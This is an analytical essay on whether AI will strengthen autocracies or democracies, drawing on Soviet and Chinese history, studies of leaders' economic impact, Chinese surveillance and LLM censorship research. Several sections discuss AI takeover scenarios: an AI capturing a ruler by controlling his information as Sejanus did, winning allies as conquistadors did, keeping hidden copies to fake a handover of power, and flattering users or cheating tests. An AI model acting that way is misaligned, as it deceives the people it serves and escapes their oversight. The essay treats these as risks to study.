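Soviet growth slowed gradually after the 1950s, and the government failed to reverse the slowdown. By Western estimates, output rose by nearly 6% a year in the 1930s, when millions died of famine, and at a similar rate in the 1950s. It rose by about 5% a year in the 1960s and 2% in the early 1980s.

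Early Soviet growth came largely from moving peasants into factories and investing a very large share of national income in machines. Planners are good at this because they can copy what richer countries have already built. But a peasant can move to a factory only once, and each additional machine adds less when there are no new workers to run it. After that, growth has to come from better methods, which the Soviet system discouraged. Managers who beat the production target usually got a higher one the next year, and those who stopped the line for a month to install new equipment risked missing the target and losing their bonus. By 1980, the Soviet Union made almost 50 percent more steel than the United States, but its main series of computers copied an IBM design from the 1960s.

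Soviet leaders knew that growth was slowing. In 1965, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin gave managers more freedom and made profit one of their goals, but the ministries soon took back most of that freedom. After 1973, high oil prices let the leadership put off further reform. When Mikhail Gorbachev attempted reform in the late 1980s, he loosened central planning before working markets existed to replace it, and the economy collapsed along with the state.

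The Soviet Union combined one-party rule with central planning, so its failure doesn't establish which was to blame. Its history still shows that rulers can recognize a problem for twenty years and fail to fix it, because the officials who would have to carry out the reform would lose from it.

### Autocracies that changed course and democracies that didn't

Other communist parties did change course. China's began to let farmers sell part of their crops after 1978, under Deng Xiaoping, and Vietnam's adopted market reforms in 1986. Both countries then grew fast for decades while their ruling parties kept power. But these reforms came only after longtime leaders had died. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and Vietnam's Le Duan died five months before his country's reforms began. The Soviet Union likewise ended mass terror only after Stalin died in 1953. A ruling party can also replace a failing leader,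 as voters can in an election, if the leader still depends on the party. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him without bloodshed, partly because his farm policies had failed.

An autocracy can move quickly once its ruler decides to. China kept its strict Covid controls through most of 2022, then dropped nearly all of them within weeks after protests that November. But it had not vaccinated enough old people first, and outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died in the wave that followed.

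Democracies can also fail to correct their mistakes. In Germany between 1930 and 1933, no party or coalition could form a stable parliamentary majority, so chancellors governed by emergency decree while unemployment rose to six million. Adolf Hitler then came to power legally and abolished the elections that could have removed him. Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and his movement took control of the courts and the electoral authorities. When the economy later shrank by about three quarters under his successor, voters could no longer remove the government. Democracy Journal cites research in which populist leaders did about as well as others for three years before the economic harm became visible. By then, a leader may have weakened the next election.

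### If AI does most of the research

Automated research would make new ideas depend less on free scientists. An autocracy wouldn't need to attract brilliant people or tolerate their opinions if it could run a million copies of a brilliant AI. For this reason, von Knebel expects democracies to have no advantage, though he accepts that human talent still limits AI development. He adds that autocracies may lose an advantage too. They can put huge resources into producing a weapon once somebody has designed it, but automation would make production easier for everyone.

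The Soviet Union had plenty of good scientists, but its main difficulty was getting factories to use their inventions. Goldstein and Salib point out that in a competitive market, companies that innovate replace those that stagnate. AI can design a better process, but it cannot make a ruler let a politically connected company go bankrupt. Democracies have a similar problem, because threatened industries lobby for protection.

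Official doctrine could also distort automated research. From the 1930s to the 1960s, the Soviet government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison. A government that trained its AI to respect official views would risk similar mistakes in economics or epidemiology, but much less so in chip design, where no party has a doctrine to defend.

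Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises growth through investment, schooling, health, economic reform and less social unrest. If AI did most of the work, schooling and health would add less to output, and investment in chips, power stations and robots would matter more. But the evidence on investment is contradictory, because Narita and Sudo attribute democracy's poor results since 2001 mainly to lower investment and trade.

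### If events move in weeks

If AI sped up technological change tenfold, a four-year term would contain as much change as 40 years do now, and voters might have no chance to remove a government until long after its mistakes had done their damage.

Democracies can also correct a government between elections. In September 2022, the British prime minister Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without saying how she would pay for them. Investors panicked, she reversed most of the plan, and her own party forced her to resign within a month. Parliamentary systems can remove a leader more easily than presidential ones, which usually require an impeachment. Holding elections more often would help less, because voters need time to see whether a policy works. AI could shorten that time by showing the effects of policies sooner, but only if voters trusted its measurements.

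The first year of the Covid pandemic provides a partial test of adaptability. Narita and Sudo found that more democratic countries had more deaths in 2020, although they warn that some governments may have misreported theirs. Their evidence suggests that democracies differed mainly in choosing weaker and narrower measures, rather than in acting more slowly. Voters' dislike of harsh measures might therefore matter more in a fast crisis than parliamentary delay. The 2020 data don't cover the effects of vaccines or China's disorderly reopening.

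AI is more likely to help rulers notice failures than to make them leave office. Von Knebel expects democracies to lose their advantage in adaptability because AI could process information centrally. That would help rulers with problems they want to solve. But Soviet leaders already knew their economy was slowing, and better information does not make rulers resign when they are the problem. Von Knebel is therefore probably right that democracies will lose part of their advantage, but wrong if he means all of it.

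AI could weaken the ways autocracies correct their mistakes. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him because he depended on them, and a ruler with obedient AI would depend on far fewer people. Mao's death opened the way to reform, but future dictators may live much longer. Goldstein and Salib give this as one reason they expect democratic error correction to become more valuable.

But if AI makes it easier to hold power permanently, elections will also be harder to sustain. Suppose each term is worth 10 to a party in office and 4 to a party in opposition, while fighting for power would bring each side an average of 6 a term after subtracting the damage from the conflict. A party that expects to win half of future elections would average about 7 a term, which is more than it would get by fighting, so it accepts defeat. If the winner could use AI to stay in power permanently, the loser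 would get only 4 a term and would do better to fight. Elections can therefore keep correcting mistakes only if the losers believe that the winners cannot make their victory permanent.

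## Comparisons with past rulers

China and Vietnam reformed their economies only after longtime leaders died, which suggests that one ruler can hold back a country. Arguments about AI and power often rest on cases like these, but the strength of this evidence depends partly on how much individual rulers matter.

### How much difference does one ruler make?

Countries often replace their leaders when the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under a new leader may owe nothing to that leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with usable growth data. They compared growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

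On average, growth neither rose nor fell, since some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. But it changed more than usual, and the variance of the changes was 31% larger than if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken found nothing unusual when they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths. They calculate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds around 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. A country that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is a third richer after 20 years than it would otherwise have been.

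Jones and Olken detected the effect only in autocracies, where it was 2.1 points a year. They argue that parliaments, parties and courts limit the good or harm a democratic leader can do. The results among autocracies support this, because the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in those with them. However, only 22 of the 57 leaders governed democracies, so the study could have missed a modest effect there. Democracies also choose leaders differently and remove bad ones sooner, and the study could not fully separate these explanations from constraints on leaders. If constraints are the reason, an autocrat who used AI to stop relying on a party would make the country's fortunes depend more on the autocrat's own abilities and whims.

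### Do successful autocrats deserve the credit?

In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) doubts that autocrats deserve credit for fast economic growth. He classed developing countries whose growth per head between 1960 and 2008 was above 4% a year as big successes, and those below −0.5% as big failures.

| Developing countries | Big failures | In between | Big successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
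| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Autocracies were only slightly more likely than democracies to be big successes. Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, but those nine were about 10% of the 89 autocracies, compared with a success rate of about 8% among democracies. All ten big failures were also autocracies.

Easterly also argues that the effect Jones and Olken found fades too quickly to explain an economic miracle. In their data, about 65% of the gap between a country's growth and the world average disappeared over the five years after a leader's death. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, by contrast, grew three to four percentage points faster than the world average for decades.

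Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell which leaders helped their economies grow. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the effects on growth of 646 leaders who had governed for at least three years. Only 44 of these effects were distinguishable from zero, 26 positive and 18 negative. Growth is so erratic that judging leaders by average growth during their time in office was less accurate than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Lee's effect was among the 44, but Deng Xiaoping's was not, because China's growth figures are volatile and most other Chinese leaders also presided over fast growth. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method gives too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed the country permanently and so raised growth under his successors too.

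*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) covers 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were no more common than chance would produce, and most took office after the boom had begun. Those with unusually bad growth were more common than chance would produce, and growth fell after they took office. By contrast, Easterly and Pennings's list is fairly balanced, with 15 leaders outside established democracies who raised growth and 13 who lowered it. The evidence that bad autocrats can damage an economy is therefore stronger than the evidence that good ones can improve it.

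### Which rulers people remember

The rulers who come to mind are an unrepresentative sample. Easterly found that between 1960 and 2008 the New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles on each autocracy that was a big success and 5,700 on each that was a big failure. Part of the gap reflects China's size, but a reader would still hear far more about Deng than about Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who spent about $30 million of the Central African Republic's money on his coronation as emperor. NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* points out that calling the successful autocrats benevolent doesn't help if their success is the only evidence for it.

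People also give leaders too much credit and blame. In one experiment that Easterly describes, groups of different sizes tried to solve a coordination problem, which is harder for a large group. Observers attributed the difference in results to the leaders' skill, though the experimenters had picked the leaders at random.

One ruler's history can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. It is relevant to AI only if the same causes would still operate, which is often doubtful because an AI can act in many places at once through copies, need not die, may not need human followers, and can change when retrained.

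### Napoleon and Hitler: conquerors unite their enemies

Napoleon and Hitler are usually cited as evidence that no state can conquer all the others, because a state that becomes too strong frightens the rest into joining forces. Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, but in 1813 both fought alongside Russia against him. Winston Churchill, a longtime opponent of communism, promised to help Stalin on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

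Ancient China provides the best example of a state defeating its rivals despite their alliances against it. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six rivals one after another. They had allied against it many times, but Qin bribed their ministers and offered the states separate peace deals, and each state hoped that another would do the fighting. Napoleon also defeated several coalitions before one beat him.

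AI could weaken coalitions like the one that defeated Napoleon. In 1813 the allies planned to retreat from any army that Napoleon led in person and attack his marshals, who were worse generals. That plan would not work against an AI commander that could be copied into every army. Napoleon also lost most of the roughly 600,000 men he took into Russia and had to replace them with inexperienced recruits, whereas a country with automated factories would need only materials and time to replace lost machines. Rivals might also miss the danger if a company or state gained power by supplying their AI, because it would not look like a conqueror.

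On the other hand, while Austria could not copy Napoleon, a state that stole the files of a leading AI model could run copies of it and retrain them to fight for its own side.

### Stalin and Mao: fear hides failure

In 1958, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The Communist Party merged the country's farms into about 25,000 communes, abolished private plots and fed people in communal canteens. It sent tens of millions of peasants to make steel, much of it useless, in backyard furnaces while crops rotted in the fields.

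Few people dared to object. In 1957, the party had punished around half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticism it had invited. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and some moved ripe rice plants from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million.

The state then calculated its share from the inflated harvest reports. If a district grew 200 tonnes and reported 375, a levy of one quarter would take 94 tonnes, nearly half of the real crop. When collectors found less grain than districts had reported, officials accused peasants of hiding it. In 1959, China exported about four million tonnes of grain.

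That July, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter that described the problems in careful terms. Mao circulated it to the party's leaders, accused Peng of plotting against the party and dismissed him. A new purge followed, officials again took too much grain, and 1960 became the deadliest year. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people, officials blocked the roads to keep starving people from leaving and intercepted letters asking for help. Around a million people died there. Estimates of the death toll for the whole country range from about 15 million to 45 million.

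From late 1960, the party allowed private plots again and began to import grain. In 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a party conference that the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao later turned on him, and Liu died in detention in 1969.

In 1958, fear kept officials from telling Mao the true size of the harvest, and after Peng told him the truth, it kept others from repeating it. Stalin dealt with bad news in much the same way. When the Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than he had predicted, partly because of famine, he suppressed the results and had leading statisticians shot.

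But Stalin could learn when he had to. After terrible defeats in 1941 and 1942, he gave his generals more freedom and reduced the power of the political officers who watched them, and the Soviet army later won the war. Nobody could hide the German army outside Moscow from him, and he would probably have been killed if the Soviet Union had lost. Subordinates' fear of a ruler does the most harm when failures happen far from the capital and the people they hurt cannot threaten him.

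AI officials might report harvests honestly, since they have no families to protect and no prison to fear, but a ruler can retrain them. Mao could dismiss Peng Dehuai, but he couldn't make him believe in the record harvest. An autocrat who retrained an AI whenever its reports displeased him would end up with one that gave only pleasant reports. The Great Leap famine also eased partly because men like Liu Shaoqi, on whom Mao still depended, pressed for a retreat. A ruler whose state ran on AI might not depend on anyone who could do the same.

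### Lee Kuan Yew and Deng: an able autocrat can adapt

According to Elysian's *So, America wants a dictator*, the writer Curtis Yarvin, who wants a chief executive with absolute power to run the United States, points to Singapore and to China under Deng Xiaoping. Both countries adapted quickly. When Singapore fell into recession in 1985, Lee Kuan Yew's government cut employers' mandatory pension contributions from 25% of wages to 10% within about a year, to save jobs. Deng tried out foreign investment and market prices in a few coastal zones before extending them to the rest of China.

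Mobutu Sese Seko had at least as much freedom of action in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rizio and Skali report that income per head more than halved during his 32 years in power, while he built up a fortune of about $5 billion. Able autocrats also leave mistakes uncorrected. China introduced its one-child policy under Deng and kept it until 2015, although in the early 1990s births had already fallen below the level needed to keep the population stable. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) rated governments on their commitment to the long-term common good. Singapore scored well, but democracies scored higher on average.

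Lee and Deng also had reasons to govern well that AI might remove. Singapore has no natural resources, so Lee needed educated workers, and foreign companies could leave if he treated them badly. Deng needed farmers to work harder.

An AI with Lee Kuan Yew's abilities would be hard to recognize, though some people might hope for one because it could advise every ministry at once and would leave no succession problem. Easterly and Pennings could not identify most good leaders from several years of growth figures, and an AI's record in office would be just as hard to judge.

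### Washington: giving up power can strengthen a system

George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in December 1783, although unpaid officers had threatened Congress that spring. In 1796 he declined to seek a third term as president. Nobody won a third term until 1940, and the United States added a two-term limit to its constitution in 1951. Washington's example made it easier for the losers of an election to believe that the winners would eventually leave office.

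Like Washington, the Roman emperor Diocletian gave up power, but with far worse results. He had divided the empire among four rulers and arranged a succession before he retired in 305, yet within two years his successors were fighting one another. Washington handed power back to a Congress and states that many other people wanted to preserve, whereas Diocletian's system depended on him. China's experience was closer to Rome's. Its 1982 constitution, adopted under Deng, limited presidents to two terms, but the legislature removed the limit in 2018 at the request of the party under Xi Jinping.

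An AI's resignation would be harder to trust than George Washington's. Washington and his officers went home to their farms. An AI that appeared to hand over control might have a copy running elsewhere, so people would also have to control the chips it could run on. Developers might train an AI to give up power whenever the law required it, but the effect of that training would last only until someone retrained the AI.

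### Tiberius and Sejanus: a deputy can capture a ruler

Harari's favourite example of a vulnerable ruler is the emperor Tiberius. In AD 26 Tiberius moved to the island of Capri and left much of Rome's business to Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled much of what the emperor heard. In a passage from his book *Nexus* reproduced by Newwz Space, Harari argues that an AI could seize power most easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", without escaping from a laboratory. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* describes the method as controlling the ruler's information, which would leave the ruler a puppet.

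In AD 31, after a warning that reportedly came from his sister-in-law Antonia, Tiberius secretly transferred command of the guard from Sejanus to an officer named Macro. He then sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read. Tiberius survived because he had a source of information that Sejanus did not control and another officer to turn to. He would have had neither if copies of one AI had sorted his letters, run his guard and supplied the replacement commander.

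Some deputies have succeeded in replacing their rulers. In 751 Pepin, the chief minister of the Franks, deposed the last Merovingian king and took the throne, but only after his family had spent decades winning over the nobles. An AI that ran the army and the tax office might not need to win anyone over. It might also gain power without seeking it, since a ruler who approves whatever the AI recommends has already handed it most decisions.

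Democratic leaders can also become isolated. After Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in 1919, his wife and his doctor decided for months who could see him and what he read. Congress and the courts kept working without him, which supports Harari's view that divided power limits the damage.

The Roman emperor Tiberius could not examine what Sejanus, the commander of his guard, really wanted. A ruler who owns an AI can test it thousands of times in invented situations and retrain it if it behaves badly. This gives a careful ruler an advantage over past rulers, unless the ruler's engineers, or the foreign company that built the AI, can secretly retrain it too.

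### Cortés, Pizarro and the East India Company: a small force can take a large state

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to challenge the idea that an AI would need godlike technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec Empire and its several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

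Local allies made up most of the conquistadors' strength. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala, a longtime enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war, took the emperor hostage and ruled through puppets. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo concludes that conquest is largely diplomatic, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. In his AI scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

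In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel similarly fears that AIs will play people off against each other, as the East India Company did with the provinces of India, before people can do the same to the AIs. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company troops defeated an army of around 50,000 led by the ruler of Bengal. They won because one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a deal with the Company and kept much of the army out of the fight. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne and removed him three years later.

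As a counterexample, the same company went to war in 1686 with the Mughal Empire, which was then strong and united, and lost. It had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a large fine. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and above all by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. According to a review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Europeans generally had to ally with local elites before they could even set up trading posts in Asia. These cases suggest that a small force can take over a divided state much more easily than a united one.

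Smallpox is another possible explanation, since it killed a large part of the population of Mexico during Cortés's campaign. When critics raised this, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. He has a point about Afonso, whose victories did not depend on an epidemic, but the caveat was right for Cortés and Pizarro, who both benefited from disease and existing conflicts.

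Kokotajlo's choice of cases is better than it looks. He first thought of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. But he looked only for successes. When asked later about failures, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and found little, and that many of their members had starved. He also notes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell.

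Both ways of counting are useful because most expeditions failed, but one success was enough to bring down an empire. If 40 AI systems each made one independent attempt to take over a state, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because a state that survived one would probably improve its defences.

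The local allies had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans used the Spanish to destroy an old enemy, and the Spanish later treated them better than other peoples. For years the Spanish left most local rulers in place and governed through them. An AI takeover could look similar at first, with the same ministers in office and an AI directing their decisions.

Conquistadors could retreat to the coast and get more men and supplies by sea. An AI would have no such refuge if people cut off its power before it had robots or human allies to defend it, and it could make more copies of itself only if it could get enough chips. People could also retrain it, though it might escape that as Cortés escaped arrest. The governor of Cuba sent an army twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and persuaded the survivors to join him.

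### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that leaders with unusually dark personalities, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, contributed heavily to some of history's worst disasters. They meant people who combine narcissism, lack of remorse, skill at manipulation and pleasure in cruelty. Such people are rare but probably more common among dictators, because someone who can betray friends without guilt has an advantage in a coup or a purge. The historical evidence is hard to judge because no psychologist ever tested leaders like Stalin, and biographers who infer his personality from his crimes would be reasoning in a circle if they used it to explain those crimes.

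A leader can also do enormous harm without enjoying it. Fanatics are certain that they are right, divide the world into good and evil, and think their cause justifies any means. Pol Pot's government in Cambodia tried to create a perfect farming society and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly eight million people in less than four years. Fanaticism can also influence democracies. Fear of communism led the United States to support the Indonesian army as it and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966. American officials kept their part in this secret, which suggests that they expected objections at home. The victims could not vote in American elections, and the checks on these officials came much too late to help them.

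AI models are selected very differently from dictators who come to power in coups. Developers keep the versions that users like and that pass tests, and a model needs neither cruelty nor a desire for glory to do well at these. But it may please users by flattering them, or pass tests by cheating without getting caught. Training could therefore favour skilled manipulation but not the other dark traits. A malevolent ruler might then choose AI that will carry out any order, however cruel. If AI systems later competed for money and influence, those that pursued power most effectively would also tend to spread, whatever their developers had intended.

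Fanaticism might last longer in AI than in people. Revolutionary movements usually lose their fervour as the founders die and their successors grow tired or want a comfortable life. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress within three years of Stalin's death. AI officials trained on a founder's doctrine would not tire of it or grow old. Retraining could change their beliefs much faster than a human party's beliefs change, but only if someone with access to the systems wanted to retrain them, and a fanatical founder would probably give access only to true believers.

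## How governments have used AI so far

China's government still watches its people through informers, neighbours and police officers, as Stalin and Mao did, but over the past decade or so it has also bought facial recognition on a huge scale. Economists can use the government's purchase records to check whether the technology prevents protest.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. They collected 9,267 incidents of local unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands on officials and threats such as boycotts. They compared these with about three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. In one of those 28,023, a city police department in the north-eastern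 Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Chinese security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more incidents than normal in one quarter, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. This correlation could be misleading if, for example, fast-growing cities have both more protests and bigger police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of unrest that could be predicted from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm affects whether anyone joins in, but it gives the police little other reason to buy software. The effect estimated this way was nearly twice as large.

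It was harder to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that normally encourages protest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. If such weather would bring 20 extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, it would bring about 15 to one with an amount one standard deviation above average, and about 10 if the police there had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that the security systems themselves had the effect, rather than some general difference between more and less modern cities.

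This second result is less certain than the first. In two of the four versions of the statistical model, it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the weather already discouraged protest, having more AI made no clear difference.

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small sign that rulers can keep control with fewer people, as selectorate theory would predict, though someone still has to read the system's reports.

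The suppliers also gained. Two years after its first security contract in an area with unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. The increase included commercial software, probably because police data on millions of faces can also help train products for shops. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that had won other government contracts in places with similar unrest, a large difference given that only about 1% of them exported at all.

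Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They counted software releases, most of which were small improvements. Because they looked only at facial-recognition companies, they could not tell whether the boom drew engineers away from more useful work. They also did not compare China with a democracy. They point out that American military spending helped to create the internet, so a democracy's security agencies can also stimulate innovation. The study is good evidence that an autocracy can pay for its own surveillance industry without stifling it, but weak evidence that autocracies gain more from AI than democracies do.

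### Protest has continued

The unrest data end in 2020, and China has added much more surveillance since. *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* (Voelsen and Schade, 2026), a paper for the German foreign-policy institute SWP, warns that AI could promote digital authoritarianism, generally understood as using digital technology to control a population. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such control is real. In Xinjiang, the authorities combine biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores to watch the Uyghur population. But Carrozza and colleagues also cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent across China.

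The two findings are compatible because facial recognition could prevent a quarter of the protests that bad weather or bad luck would set off, while unpaid wages, land seizures and unfinished homes cause many more protests. People with a strong enough grievance can organise by word of mouth. The protests that helped to end China's Covid controls in 2022 spread despite heavy censorship, so a movement that gets past surveillance can still win concessions.

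Carrozza and colleagues suggest that surveillance might even cause protest, because people who know the state is watching them trust it less and so protest more. That is possible, but bad government could cause both the distrust and the protest. The number of protests also doesn't measure how safe the regime is, because the party can tolerate thousands of wage disputes as long as they stay local, and facial recognition may help keep them local.

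### Censorship in Chinese language models

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, give chatbot companies much the same duties as social media companies already had. A company must register its model with the internet regulator before releasing it to the public. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not harm the nation's image or encourage people to overturn the socialist system.

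*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. DeepSeek, the newest of the four, refused 36% of the time, while none of the foreign models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

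Training data could explain some of this, since censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the foreign ones when asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the new rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM might also have been more open because it came from a university. Still, government pressure fits the whole pattern better than the alternatives.

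*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit, reports that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, not counting polite refusals. More often the censorship was in the wording, and DeepSeek's written reasoning did not match the answer it then gave. This is more worrying than a refusal because users who are refused at least know that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

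This censorship can spread abroad. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models' answers about Taiwan, cites research that found the same censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model across several languages. The research also found it in models distilled from R1, which are trained to imitate its answers. A foreign company that builds on a free Chinese model may therefore unintentionally pass on the Chinese government's version of events.

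American models have political leanings as well. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found clear differences between models from different regions, but also among American models. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused harmless political prompts. An American who distrusts one company's model can switch to another with a different slant, whereas every public model in China has to satisfy the same regulator. The American government isn't neutral either, since a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only models that the administration considers free of ideological bias.

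Censorship has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, presumably because most uses, such as programming and mathematics, don't involve censored topics. Censorship may do more harm inside the government, where officials need accurate answers about public discontent. The leadership could give these officials an uncensored model, but it would have to trust them to use it.

### Exports of surveillance

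Chinese companies sell surveillance systems to many kinds of government. According to Carrozza and colleagues, Myanmar's military government wants them, as do governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. China took decades to build its own system on top of neighbourhood committees and local police stations. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package. Carrozza and colleagues therefore think AI matters more in countries between democracy and autocracy, whose rulers could use it as a shortcut, than in established autocracies. Once a system is connected to the national identity database, a later government may find it hard to remove.

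If China's AI exports make the countries that buy them more autocratic, AI could help the autocratic side by adding to its number, even if it did little for China itself. But there is still little evidence that the exports have this effect. Governments that are already becoming more autocratic have more reason to buy, so a purchase may be a result of the change rather than its cause. A poor country may also lack the staff to run what it has bought.

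Democracies, like China, help to spread security technology by selling it abroad. The records that Beraja and colleagues used to trace exports include security systems from the German company Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police.

### Consultation and administration in democracies

Democratic governments have also used AI to listen to citizens. In 2024, Taiwan's government invited about 450 randomly chosen people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements in small video groups. Software from Stanford University moderated the discussions. The legislature passed a law against such advertisements a few months later. In 2025, the British government used an AI tool to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and said that the results closely matched those of human readers.

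According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), Stanford's laboratory is introducing AI moderators in more than 40 countries. The piece also warns that people could flood public consultations with AI-written comments or leave their political participation entirely to AI agents. A ministry that used AI to summarise AI-written comments would learn very little about its citizens.

The effect of a consultation also depends on who runs it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that AI projects led by policymakers or technology companies tend to have larger and quicker effects than those led by politicians or civil society, because they have more money and technical skill. The most influential projects may therefore be those in which the government chooses the question. Autocracies can hold such consultations too. China's legislature regularly invites comments on draft laws, but China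 offers the public no way to remove a government that ignores the comments.

Governments are also bringing AI into decisions about individuals. *Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben* (Biselli, 2026) describes a planned German law that would further automate asylum and visa cases. The government's integration commissioner welcomes the plan, while human rights organisations warn of discrimination in decisions that people's lives depend on.

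From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and foreign nationality raised a family's risk score. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister's party won the election two months later. Democratic error correction worked, but it was slow and mostly came too late to help the families.

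### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies are buying much of the same surveillance technology as autocracies. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state police laws in Germany. They would let the police use AI to investigate crimes, monitor public places and search the internet as if it were a police database.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically. The ruling limited how the police could use AI but did not stop its spread. The court had not forbidden the technology, and Hesse passed a revised law the same year.

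*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes how US government agencies buy data such as the locations of people's phones. It adds that officials have used two facial-recognition tools, Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify, to identify and punish protesters. The essay gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. Even occasional use could discourage people from protesting, because they cannot know whether the police will identify them.

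The equipment alone is therefore a poor guide to a political system. A better test is whether a court can order the police to stop using it, and whether the police obey.

### Washington and the AI companies

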